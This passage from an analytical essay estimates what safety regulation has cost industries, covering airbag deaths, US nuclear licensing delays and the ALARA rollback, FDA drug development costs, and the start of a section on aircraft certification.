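An airbag has to inflate in a fraction of a second, and the federal test required airbags to protect an unbelted adult. A child in the front seat, or a short driver sitting close to the wheel, could take the full force of the bag as it opened. Infants in rear-facing seats were at particular risk. NHTSA attributed about 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Most of the dead were children, and nearly all the deaths involved cars built before the 1998 model year.

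The agency responded by urging parents to put children in the back. From 1995 it also allowed an off switch for the passenger's airbag in pickups and other vehicles with no room for a child seat in the back, and by model year 1998 almost 42% of light trucks had one. In March 1997 it relaxed the crash test so that carmakers could install less forceful airbags. Between 2003 and 2006 it phased in airbags that stay off, or open gently, when a small child is in the seat. Simons's estimates suggest that this last change raised the cost of a passenger's airbag by about half, from $133 to $198.

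These deaths support the opponents' case, but they don't show that a longer delay would have helped. Airbags still had this danger when they reached the mass market, twenty years after the first proposal. A better argument is that the government should have tested them on ordinary roads before requiring them everywhere. Coleman's trial would have done that, although the danger was so rare that it might have caused only a few deaths among 500,000 cars. Adams cancelled the trial, and the problem emerged in the 1990s, when millions of cars already had airbags.

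## How far did safety rules raise the cost of nuclear power?

Carmakers kept selling cars while they fought the airbag. An electricity company building a nuclear reactor was in a weaker position, because it needed the government's permission to start building and again to start operating. In between, it borrowed heavily and earned nothing from the plant. Any delay cost money, and a new safety requirement could force the company to tear out work it had already paid for.

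American reactors became far more expensive during the 1970s and 1980s, and nobody began building a new one for about thirty years after 1979. Safety rules contributed to both, but researchers disagree about how much. No one has measured what each rule added to the cost of a reactor, as NHTSA's contractors did for cars by taking them apart.

### Permits, doses and redesigns

A company first applied for a construction permit and later, once construction was well under way, for an operating licence. At each stage the regulator's staff reviewed the plans, and opponents could contest them at a public hearing. The first regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also had to promote nuclear power. Congress broke it up, and a separate safety agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over regulation in 1975.

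By then licensing had become much slower. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled for local opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, who had argued that the AEC was not complying with a new environmental law. The ruling required the AEC to write its own environmental impact statement for each plant instead of relying on the company's, and to consider more than radiation. The AEC did not appeal, and licensing stopped for 18 months while the agency changed its procedures.

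Benson (2022) collected the review times in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*. Construction permits issued before the ruling took 14 months on average, compared with 40 months for applications pending at the time and 33 months for later ones. The average for operating licences rose from 21 months before the ruling to 46 months for reactors then under review.

The ruling can't explain all of this, because permit reviews were already getting longer in the late 1960s and operating licence reviews kept getting longer well after the AEC had adapted to it. Benson puts the turning point at about 1970, when the number of new requirements also began to rise.

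In a 1979 study that Benson summarises, Linda Cohen concluded that licensing delays came mainly from the regulator's own uncertainty about whether reactors were safe, rather than from obstructive opponents. She found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. Permits still took about 11 months longer when somebody objected that a plant might fail to prevent or contain an accident. Cohen warned that faster licensing might threaten safety.

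Radiation rules added a different kind of cost. The legal limit is 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public (a rem is a unit of radiation dose that reflects the likely harm to the body). Since 1971 operators have also had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below the legal limits. ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, down to zero. If that is right, any reduction in dose lowers the risk, so adding more shielding always has some benefit.

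An operator therefore has to decide when the next reduction in radiation dose costs too much. The American Institute of Physics reports that the NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable limit. By that measure, a shield that spares fifty workers a tenth of a rem each saves 5 person-rem and is worth up to $26,000. The NRC says many companies spend far more than this. It is hard to say whether the extra spending is voluntary, because a company that can't tell what an inspector will consider reasonable may overspend to be safe.

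Probably the most expensive changes were the ones that arrived during construction. Companies often began building before their engineers had finished the design, and a new requirement could then reach a plant with its pipes and concrete already in place. Some requirements reached even finished plants. In 1972 the AEC opened hearings on emergency cooling systems, which keep a reactor's core from melting in an accident. The hearings lasted eighteen months and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony, and the AEC applied the resulting standards to reactors it had already licensed. (This was a rare step, and the NRC now works under limits on changing the rules for licensed reactors.)

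### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Very little radiation reached the public. The NRC stopped issuing licences until February 1980 while its staff investigated the accident and reviewed the rules. It then demanded much more documentation of how companies built their plants.

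The broadest study of nuclear construction costs was published in 2016 by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. It covers 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all those ever built, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the institute, which favours nuclear power. The study compares overnight costs, meaning what each plant would have cost if built all at once, with no interest on borrowed money. American reactors under construction at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished earlier, and they took 2.2 times as long to build.

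The 180% increase for reactors isn't directly comparable with the 6.5% that federal standards added to cars, because it covers everything companies spent on construction, for whatever reason, while the car figure covers only what the law required. The reactor figure also compares different reactors in different years, so it can't separate the effects of the accident from those of rules already on the way. It leaves out plants that companies never finished, so if they tended to abandon their most troubled projects, the true increase was larger.

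Costs also varied a lot among plants that faced the same regulator. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took only six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, which the institute considers fairly competitive for a large power plant. A well-run project could apparently still meet the post-1979 rules at a tolerable price.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, sharply criticized the study, mainly for using overnight costs. These leave out interest, which is a large part of what a reactor costs. Suppose a company borrows an equal share of the construction cost at the end of each year, at 10% interest. Interest adds about 22% to the bill if the plant takes five years and about 78% if it takes twelve. The overnight cost is the same in both cases, so overnight costs alone don't show what delay cost the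 industry.

Koomey and colleagues also objected that the data set was secret, but the institute now offers it for download. The two sides disagree less about Three Mile Island than their tone suggests. Koomey and colleagues agree that the accident raised costs, partly through new requirements. They deny that it ended the American industry's growth, and point out that 40% of the country's reactor cancellations came before it.

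### Where the money went

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tried to find out what the extra money paid for. They first checked whether reactors got cheaper as companies repeated a design, as industry forecasts usually assume. Costs rose instead for all four standard designs that American companies built in large numbers, and for three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

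Next they used government estimates to divide the overnight cost of a standard Westinghouse reactor into 61 categories. Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. These include engineering, supervision, administration and temporary buildings, but not the labour, materials and equipment that go into the plant itself. The reactor design had not changed, but companies were paying far more people to plan, check and manage the same work.

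This fits the idea that regulation was responsible, and the officials who kept the database thought it was a large part of the cause. In 1988 they blamed the spread of safety rules and standards, along with constant redesign, rework, inflexible quality requirements, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. But the 72% doesn't measure safety costs, because it includes payroll taxes and the effects of ordinary bad planning, and leaves out any extra safety equipment, which counts as a direct cost.

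To get closer to causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that is meant to keep radioactive material in during an accident. Their model works out the cost of each part of the structure roughly as follows:

volume × (price of material + hourly wage ÷ volume installed per hour of work)

From 1976 to 1987, the building's cost rose mainly because workers installed less material per hour. The amount of concrete installed per hour fell by 50% and the amount of steel by 40%, with a particularly steep drop just after Three Mile Island. When workers install half as much concrete per hour, the labour cost of each cubic metre doubles, even if the design stays the same. From 1987 to 2017, the main cause was a new design with a steel shell five times as thick. Over the whole period, the building's cost more than doubled.

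The researchers then assigned each change to a cause, using engineering knowledge, patents and journal articles. They attribute roughly 30% of the increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff interfering with the work, for instance when an inspection delayed a crew. Another 30% or so came from research and development. Most of the rest came from a decline in workers' performance that no rule directly required. In interviews, workers at nuclear sites said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because materials or tools were missing or crews got in one another's way.

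The 30% is a share of the increase in the direct cost of the containment building, which made up only 3% to 4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. People sometimes misquote it as the share of a plant's total cost that safety rules account for. Suppose a plant costs $100, including $4 for the containment building, and the building's cost then doubles to $8. Interference would explain $1.20 of that increase, or 1.2% of the plant's original cost. Nobody has done the same calculation for the other 96% of the plant's cost.

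Even for the containment building, 30% probably underestimates what safety cost. The thicker shell is part of a system that cools the reactor in an emergency with less reliance on operators. That is a safety feature, but its cost falls under research and development because the designers also wanted a plant that was simpler to build. Some of the paperwork that slowed workers down also falls under research and development.

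### Did slower licensing make reactors safer?

Benson found that longer reviews for operating licences may have made reactors safer. Reactors that spent longer under review later had fewer reported minor safety incidents. A 1% longer review was associated with 0.4% fewer incidents a month, after adjusting for the reactor's age and technical features and for economic and political conditions. If the relationship held across the whole range, lengthening a review from 21 to 46 months would be associated with about 27% fewer incidents.

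This is a correlation, and Benson says his methods cannot establish a cause. Long reviews may have exposed faults that companies then fixed, or the companies that had to wait may have differed in ways the data don't capture, such as how much they spent on training. Minor incidents are also a questionable guide to the risk of a meltdown, which is what the public mostly cares about. Still, the result is some evidence that the delays had some safety benefit.

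### Why the orders stopped

By the 1980s American companies were proposing no new reactors and abandoning many they had begun. The causes Benson lists are high real interest rates, lower forecasts of electricity demand, and construction costs far above budget. Regulation was partly responsible for the cost overruns but had little to do with interest rates or demand forecasts.

These causes made one another worse. High interest rates made each month of regulatory delay more expensive. Changing rules made projects harder to manage, and badly managed projects had more trouble adapting to new rules. When demand was weak, companies had less reason to hurry, so some of the long construction times may reflect their own choices. Assigning each cause a separate share of the decline, for example 40% to regulation and 25% to interest rates, makes little sense because removing either might have changed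 the effect of the other.

The rules probably explain more of the rise in costs than of the end of reactor orders. Utilities that expect to sell less electricity have little use for a new power plant, even a cheap one. But the rules were very likely more than a minor factor in ending orders. Licensing times had more than doubled before Three Mile Island, and reactor orders did not recover when demand eventually did.

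Other countries offer a partial test of how much safety rules raised costs, since they had such rules too, though each set its own. Lovering and her co-authors found that costs rose much less in France than in the United States and fell continuously in South Korea. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite earlier work that found French costs fell when the same firm built several plants of the same model. South Korea began by importing large foreign designs, and a single company designs, builds, owns and runs all its reactors.

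Koomey and colleagues distrust both the French and the South Korean figures. The French data come from an official audit that, they say, wrongly left out €10 billion of construction costs. With interest included, they put the total at €106 billion instead of the €73 billion that Lovering and her co-authors used. The South Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility, and nobody independent has audited them. Outside South Korea, Koomey and colleagues see costs rising almost everywhere from the 1970s onwards.

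They are right that the Korean case is weak evidence. But even the corrected French figures don't show that costs rose as steeply there as in the United States, and neither side denies that institutions matter. American opponents had more ways to intervene, through the courts and state governments. Benson finds that operating licences took 9% longer where a state's participation was one standard deviation higher. Steady construction is possible under safety rules of some kind, at least where one company repeats one design and the rules are stable. The cost data don't show how strict the French and Korean rules were compared with the American ones.

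### Absorbed by the old plants, too much for new ones

The owners of existing reactors did absorb the cost of the changes and kept their plants running, and in 2019 nuclear plants still produced about 20% of American electricity. Most of these owners were monopolies whose prices a state commission set, so they could hope to recover their spending from customers who had no other supplier. But a study that Benson cites found that state commissions tended to allow a company a lower rate of return after protests near its plants.

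Owners of half-built plants faced a different choice. Suppose a company has spent $2 billion and needs another $1 billion to finish a plant that will be worth $1.5 billion. It should finish, even though it would never have started had it known the total would be $3 billion. So the 2.8-fold increase shows what some companies would pay to complete a reactor, but it is weak evidence of what they would have agreed to at the outset.

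The US nuclear industry started almost no new plants for three decades, and it has started only two projects since the 1990s. The owners of VC Summer in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The estimated cost of two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020. So the industry didn't sustain a cost increase of 180% on new plants. How much it could have sustained is unknown, because interest rates and demand became less favorable at the same time.

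### The retreat from ALARA

ALARA has lasted for more than fifty years, and until recently it looked secure. In 2015 petitioners asked the NRC to abandon it and the linear no-threshold model, partly because they believed small doses of radiation are good for people. The NRC refused in 2021. It found no compelling evidence of such a benefit and explained that ALARA only required operators to take reasonable measures, not to reach the lowest possible dose.

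On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. It directed the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the model behind it. The Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, partly to reduce "economic and operational burdens", according to the law firm Pillsbury. On 1 July the NRC proposed removing ALARA from the rules for civilian users of radioactive material, including hospitals.

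Under the proposal, operators would follow a "graded approach", taking more precautions as doses approach the legal limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, presented this as a gain in clarity and said in the agency's press release (2026) that "our radiation dose limits remain unchanged". The annual limits would stay at 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public, but they would become more flexible. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), a worker could receive up to 10 rem in one year, without the special exemption this now requires, if their five-year average stayed below 5 rem a year. A separate constraint on radioactive releases from a plant would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year.

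Supporters argue that ALARA never set a point at which to stop. The NRC now says that inspectors and companies have often applied it "without a reasonable stopping point", at great cost and with little benefit. Extra caution can also do harm. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026), Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gives the example of a worker who wears full protective gear and a respirator to avoid a small dose. The worker may move more slowly and suffer heat stress, which could be worse than the radiation.

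But Higley also sees a problem with keeping the 5 rem limit. The international recommendation is an average of 2 rem a year. The NRC earlier saw no need to match it because American workers were receiving much less than the limit, partly thanks to ALARA. The NRC replies that doses will stay low because work in areas with high radiation is slow and expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, would rather improve ALARA than eliminate it, and says it already allows trade-offs between dose and cost. In two large ongoing studies of radiation workers, the risk of some cancers has so far been found to rise in line with dose, even at low levels. The NRC concedes that no accepted alternative to the linear model is ready for use.

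The NRC puts the expected savings at $9.53 million a year for all the businesses it regulates. Even if the whole sum went to the country's roughly 95 power reactors, each would save only about $100,000 a year. Amir Bahadori, a radiation safety specialist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that the savings could disappear if workers demanded higher pay for a job that seemed riskier. The estimate doesn't show what ALARA has cost since 1971, because existing plants have already paid for their shielding and needn't change their programmes. Any larger savings would have to come from future reactors, and the NRC didn't estimate how much those would save.

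The timing of the NRC's proposal has more to do with demand for electricity than with new findings about radiation. The proposal cites a national energy emergency and global competition in "energy-intensive technologies like artificial intelligence" as reasons for urgent action. McDermott also links the administration's plans to rising demand from data centres.

Since State Farm, an agency that abandons a rule has had to explain why, and the NRC has been more careful than NHTSA was in 1981. It stands by its 2021 account of what ALARA requires, but argues that experience has shown the requirement to be too subjective. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, reports that the agency also considered the obvious alternative of clarifying that operators need to take only "reasonable" measures, but rejected it because it expected the same arguments to continue.

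The NRC does not appear to have issued a final rule on ALARA. Comments closed on 31 August, and the executive order's deadline for finishing all the revisions passed on 23 November 2026. On 22 October, the agency finalised a rule that lets companies reuse test data from government reactors. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) described it as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

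A week later, the NRC also completed a rule to shorten licensing hearings. Most contested hearings should end in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will start while the staff are still reviewing the application. The rule should save some time, and it leaves the safety standards unchanged. But if Cohen was right that the delays of the 1970s came mostly from the regulator's own doubts about safety, larger time savings would have to come from a faster technical review, which she thought might be dangerous.

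## What does proving a drug safe and effective cost?

A new drug, like a new reactor, earns nothing until a regulator approves it. American companies stopped ordering reactors, but they kept developing drugs under rules that require years of testing. *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021) reviewed estimates of the cost of developing a new drug that ranged from $944 million to $2.8 billion. These estimates include a great deal of spending that no rule requires and leave out the drugs that nobody developed, so they don't measure the cost of safety rules, though they are often quoted as if they did.

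### What a company has to prove

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines in the United States under terms set by two laws. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which followed a mass poisoning, required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, but not that it worked. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* explains that an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, so a drug could go on sale if the agency was slow to act.

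The amendments of 1962, which followed the thalidomide disaster, reversed that default. A company now had to wait for the FDA to say yes. It also had to supply substantial evidence that the drug was effective, from "adequate and well controlled" studies by qualified experts. (The change was a little less abrupt than it sounds. The FDA had already asked for proof of effectiveness in some cases, on the grounds that a worthless drug for a deadly disease is unsafe if a good treatment exists.)

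Testing starts in the laboratory and in animals. The company then asks for permission to test the drug in people, and the FDA has 30 days to review the request. FDA's *Step 3* describes the three phases that usually follow. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years, but it is too small to establish whether the drug helps. Phase 3 is meant to establish this, and enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years. The traditional standard for approval is two large, controlled trials.

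FDA staff then review the results and decide whether to approve the drug. Monitoring continues after approval, sometimes with further trials (phase 4), because even a big trial can miss a rare harm. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear among 3,000 volunteers.

### How $173 million becomes $879 million

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) used clinical trial contracts to estimate what companies spent on each stage of drug development between 2000 and 2018. It put the average cash cost of one successful drug at $172.7 million in 2018 dollars, including studies after approval. Several of the researchers worked at the US health department, which includes the FDA.

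But most drugs fail, and revenue from the successful ones has to cover the cost of the rest. To allow for this, Sertkaya and colleagues divide the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug entering it will reach the market. They then add the cost of capital, meaning the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, at 11% a year above inflation. The table applies this method to their averages.

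| Stage | Cash cost, one successful drug | Chance of approval from here | With failures | With failures and capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | $11.8m | 8.5% | $139m | $352m |
| Phase 1 | $7.1m | 12.5% | $57m | $110m |
| Phase 2 | $21.0m | 20.8% | $101m | $163m |
| Phase 3 | $89.3m | 57.8% | $154m | $191m |
| FDA review | $2.6m | 88.3% | $3m | $3m |
| Studies after approval | $40.9m | | $41m | $35m |
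| Total | $172.7m | | $495m | $854m |

The published totals are slightly higher, at $515.8 million and $879.3 million. Nearly all of the difference comes from the review stage, where the published figure is larger than the stated method seems to produce.

The first row, laboratory and animal tests, changes the most. These tests cost less than $12 million per candidate, but about twelve candidates enter this stage for every one that is approved, so the cost per approved drug is $139 million. Companies spend that money an average of about eight and a half years before approval, and compounding at 11% a year over that time multiplies the cost by another two and a half.

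The cost of capital adds about $360 million to the published total. Companies don't pay this amount directly, but it is a real cost because investors would put their money elsewhere if they expected no return for waiting a decade. The amount depends heavily on the interest rate the analyst picks.

### Why the estimates disagree

*Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) gives the most famous estimate, which is also one of the highest. It surveyed ten companies about 106 randomly chosen drugs and found an average cost of $1.4 billion per approved drug, including spending on failed drugs, or $2.6 billion with the cost of capital added at 10.5% a year.

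James Love, who runs an advocacy group that campaigns on drug prices, attacked this study in *The 2016 Tufts estimates*. Love (2016) thinks the study's failure rates are reasonable for some drugs but objects to its starting point, an average of $339 million spent on trials for a single drug. The companies' data are confidential, so outsiders can't check how many patients those trials enrolled or what each patient cost.

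He also points out that the researchers had no project-level data on the work before human trials. They assumed that it made up a fixed share of spending, and this assumption accounts for $1.1 billion of the $2.6 billion once the cost of capital is included. Sertkaya and colleagues borrowed the same ratio for their first stage, so about 40% of their final figure also depends on it.

Wouters, McKee and Luyten, in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine* (2020), tried to avoid secret data by using public companies' filings with the financial regulator. They found usable figures for only 63 of the 355 drugs approved between 2009 and 2018, most of them from smaller firms. People still quote their original results, a median cost of $985 million per drug and a mean of $1.3 billion, but a correction in 2022 raised both.

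In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND instead compared companies' total research budgets with the number of months patients spent in their trials. Each extra month of one patient's participation was associated with about $6,500 more in spending. They then counted the patient-months behind 38 drugs approved in 2019.

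| Estimate | Direct spending | With failures and capital | Cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues, mean (2013 dollars) | $339m (trials only) | $2,558m | 10.5% |
| Wouters and colleagues, median (2018 dollars) | | $1,142m | 10.5% |
| Wouters and colleagues, mean (2018 dollars) | | $1,559m | 10.5% |
| Sertkaya and colleagues, mean (2018 dollars) | $173m | $879m | 11% |
| Mulcahy and colleagues, median (2019 dollars) | $150m | $708m | 8.1% |
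| Mulcahy and colleagues, mean (2019 dollars) | $369m | $1,310m | 8.1% |

The gap between RAND's median and its mean comes from a few drugs that were very expensive to develop. Leaving out two of the 38 lowers the mean by about a quarter. For a typical drug, $700 million is probably a better guide than $2.6 billion, though a company that can't predict which of its drugs will be expensive has to budget for the mean.

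### How much of this is the cost of the rules?

These totals cover the whole process of turning a molecule into a product, so none of them measures only the cost attributable to regulation. Even without a regulator, a company would have to find out whether its drug killed people, if only because of lawsuits, and it would want some idea of the right dose. Mulcahy and colleagues add that companies also use their research budgets for trials that support advertising claims or extend a drug to new groups of patients, and they say their method can't separate these from the trials needed for approval.

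Spending on failed drugs is harder to classify. If a drug does nothing, the company lost its money because of biology. But without the 1962 law it might have sold the drug anyway, in which case the law turned a product into a loss from the company's point of view.

The cost of pivotal trials, which the FDA relies on to decide whether a drug works, comes closest to what regulation requires companies to spend. Companies ran 138 of these trials for the 59 new drugs that the agency approved in 2015 and 2016. The median trial cost $19 million and the average was roughly $31 million, or about $73 million per approved drug. Costs ranged from about $2 million, for a trial of four patients with a rare metabolic disorder, to about $347 million, for one that tested a heart-failure drug against an existing treatment.

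Some estimates are higher. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* puts the cost of the median phase 3 trial at $19 million to $200 million. But the $200 million figure comes from DiMasi and colleagues, and it seems to cover all of a drug's phase 3 testing rather than one trial.

So the direct cost of the central requirement is somewhere near $73 million to $89 million for a successful drug, not counting the cost of delay. If a company could skip phase 3, it would save $191 million of the $854 million in the first table, so phase 3 adds about 29% to the cost of developing a drug without it. The drug would also reach the market about 26 months sooner, which would save another $132 million in the cost of capital tied up in the earlier work. Counting both savings, phase 3 raises the cost of development by about 61%, and two-fifths of that increase comes from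 the delay.

This estimate comes from a thought experiment, not a measurement of the law's effect. It includes some large trials that companies would run anyway to persuade doctors and insurers, which makes it too high, and it leaves out the earlier stages that the FDA also requires, which makes it too low.

The same burden looks much smaller as a share of sales, which is the fairer comparison with cars. Sertkaya and colleagues report that the drug industry spent 17.7% of its sales on research and development in 2019. If phase 3 trials made up 31% of that spending, as they do in the first table before the cost of capital, they cost about 5.5% of sales. That is in the same range as the share of a car's price that federal standards account for, about 6.1%. The drug figure is a rough calculation from averages and may include trials that no rule required.

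### The drugs nobody made

Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) reported that American companies introduced about 40 new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient nobody has sold before) a year in the decade before the 1962 amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, Peltzman built a statistical model that predicted new drugs from the size of the market, fitted it to the years before 1962, and projected it forward. The model predicted that the old rate would continue, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

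Peltzman then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money patients saved by not buying useless ones. He judged from the sales of new drugs that doctors had not often been fooled into prescribing useless ones before 1962, so the savings were small. He concluded that, on balance, the amendments harmed patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their prescriptions.

The FDA later reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 and found about a third of them ineffective. This weakens Peltzman's argument but doesn't refute it. If a third of the 40 drugs a year were useless, about 27 were useful, and a fall from 27 to 16 is still a loss of about 40%. (The comparison is loose, since the FDA's review also covered new versions of older drugs.) Defenders of the law also argued that the missing drugs were mostly minor, which a simple count can't show.

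A more serious problem is that the decline began before 1962 and also happened in other countries. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, the American rules roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Britain is an imperfect baseline because it tightened its own controls after thalidomide, but it is better than Peltzman's projection. This increase, about 100% of development cost, is also the closest thing in this literature to a measured alignment tax.

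If a drug that would save 1,000 lives a year arrives two years late, 2,000 people die who might have lived, and their deaths don't appear in the company's accounts or the regulator's. Officials also have more reason to fear approving a dangerous drug than delaying a good one, because people harmed by a drug can be identified and may take legal action, while those a delayed drug would have helped rarely know it.

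The cost of proving that a drug works keeps some drugs from being developed, and this is clearest with rare diseases. The cost doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of people who need the drug, so it weighs most heavily on small markets. In *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, an article in the FDA's own magazine, Meadows (2006) says that manufacturers could rarely make a profit on drugs for rare diseases before 1983. That year the Orphan Drug Act offered tax credits for trials and seven years without competition for the same use. In 2015 and 2016, 27 of the 59 new drugs had orphan status. Some companies define diseases narrowly to qualify, but many of these drugs would probably not exist if their developers had borne the full cost.

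### What helps companies bear it

The 1962 law could have been much harder on the industry. Senator Estes Kefauver's original bill included price controls, but Congress removed them. Companies had to spend more on testing but could still set their own prices.

Patents make that freedom valuable. Without them, rivals could sell the same molecule without having paid for any trials. But a patent lasts 20 years from filing, and in Sertkaya and colleagues' data, nearly ten years pass between the start of laboratory tests and approval. A company that files early can lose half its protection to testing.

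Congress gave some of that time back in 1984 with the Hatch-Waxman Act, which extends patents and bars the FDA from approving a generic copy for a certain period (Maliha, 2018). In return, the Act let generic makers show that their version was equivalent instead of repeating the original trials. The developer thus pays for the evidence, recovers the money while it has the market to itself, and then loses most of its advantage. Later laws offered similar bargains for particular kinds of evidence, such as six more months of exclusivity for testing a drug in children.

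Insurance also helps, because most American patients pay only part of a drug's price. They are therefore less likely to turn down an expensive drug than a car buyer is to turn down an expensive car. Drug prices in the United States are two to three times those in other countries.

Wouters, Berenbrok and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs*, found no correlation between research costs and prices across 60 drugs. By the time a drug goes on sale, the research money has already been spent, and the company charges whatever the market will pay. The cost of testing matters earlier, when the company decides which drugs are worth developing. Companies therefore pass on research costs across the whole range of products, with a few very profitable drugs supporting the rest.

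Whether companies need all this help is disputed. *Supplementary protection certificates and their impact on access to medicines in Europe* says there is "scant" evidence that they couldn't recover their costs without extended exclusivity. Sertkaya and colleagues cite a study that put the profitability of large drug companies at 13.8%, compared with 7.7% for other large companies. Large drug companies are not near the limit of what they can bear, but the comparison leaves out the many small companies that ran out of money before their first approval.

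Since 1992 drug companies have also paid the FDA user fees in exchange for a promise to meet targets for review times. Meadows reports that the money allowed a 60% increase in the staff assigned to new drug applications, and that by 2002 the target for a standard review was 10 months. Faster reviews reduced the cost of the rules without changing what companies had to prove. Two decades of complaints that Americans got new medicines later than people in other countries largely died down.

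### Cheaper proof or weaker proof?

The FDA has recently tried to reduce the burden in several ways. In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase out animal tests for antibodies and some other drugs, and to use computer models and laboratory-grown human tissue instead. Congress had removed the legal requirement for animal tests in 2022. In June 2025 the FDA introduced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, promising a decision within one or two months. And in February 2026 Marty Makary, then the commissioner, and his colleague Vinay Prasad wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one pivotal trial, backed by other evidence, would replace two as the default.

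Relying on a single trial lowers the standard in principle. By the usual statistical convention, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of looking effective in two independent trials. The FDA could make up for this by demanding a larger trial or a more convincing result, and other evidence may also help. The change is smaller in practice, because 27 of the 59 drugs approved in 2015 and 2016 already had only one pivotal trial.

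The savings are also modest. Sertkaya and colleagues count an average of three phase 3 trials per drug, so dropping one might save around $64 million, or 7% of the total, including the cost of failures and capital. It would save little time if the trials would have run at the same time. Cost may depend more on what a trial has to measure than on how many trials there are. Among the trials behind the 2015 and 2016 approvals, those that tracked outcomes such as deaths or hospital stays cost $65 million on average, compared with $24 million for those that tracked a substitute, such as a laboratory measurement. However, a better laboratory result doesn't always mean that patients live longer.

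Faster review could save more than dropping a trial, even though the review itself costs almost nothing. Cutting review from 16 months to two would reduce the cost of capital by about $100 million per drug. This need not lower the standard if the FDA assigns more reviewers, as it did with user fees, but it might if the same reviewers have less time for each application. The case for replacing animal tests also depends on whether the new methods catch as many dangerous drugs, which will take years of human trials to find out.

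Another programme, a pilot described in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026), pairs drug companies with research institutions to start human trials sooner. It is part of a wider plan called Operation Trialblazer, and part of the motive is foreign competition. *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that American trials keep losing ground to China, and its title suggests that some people in the industry are sceptical of the plan.

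The agency is also short of people to carry out these plans. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in November that it had still not recovered from a mass departure of staff in 2025. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported on 1 December that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. Companies planning a trial today need to know what evidence the FDA will accept several years from now, but a new commissioner can fairly easily change a default that a predecessor announced in a journal article.

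## What does safety certification add to the cost of flying?

An aircraft maker, like a drug company, needs a regulator's permission before it can sell a new product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also approves the factory, the airline, the crew and the people who repair the plane, and it can order changes to an aircraft decades after approving the design. Airlines have paid for all of this and kept growing. Nobody has added up the total cost the way NHTSA did for cars, but enough of the individual costs have been estimated to give a rough idea of its size.

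### Layers of approval

Certification starts with the type certificate, a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. To get one, the maker tests parts and whole airframes on the ground, flies several test aircraft, and shows that the design meets each standard. The maker then needs approval for its factory, which requires showing that the planes built there match the approved drawings. Every finished plane also needs an airworthiness certificate.

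The airline needs a certificate too, and must follow approved programmes for maintenance and training. Its pilots and mechanics need licences, and pilots face repeated tests and limits on their working hours. The FAA is still adding requirements. AEA's *FAA expands applicability and revises SMS* describes a 2024 rule that requires charter operators and many aircraft makers to run a safety management system, a formal procedure for finding and controlling hazards.

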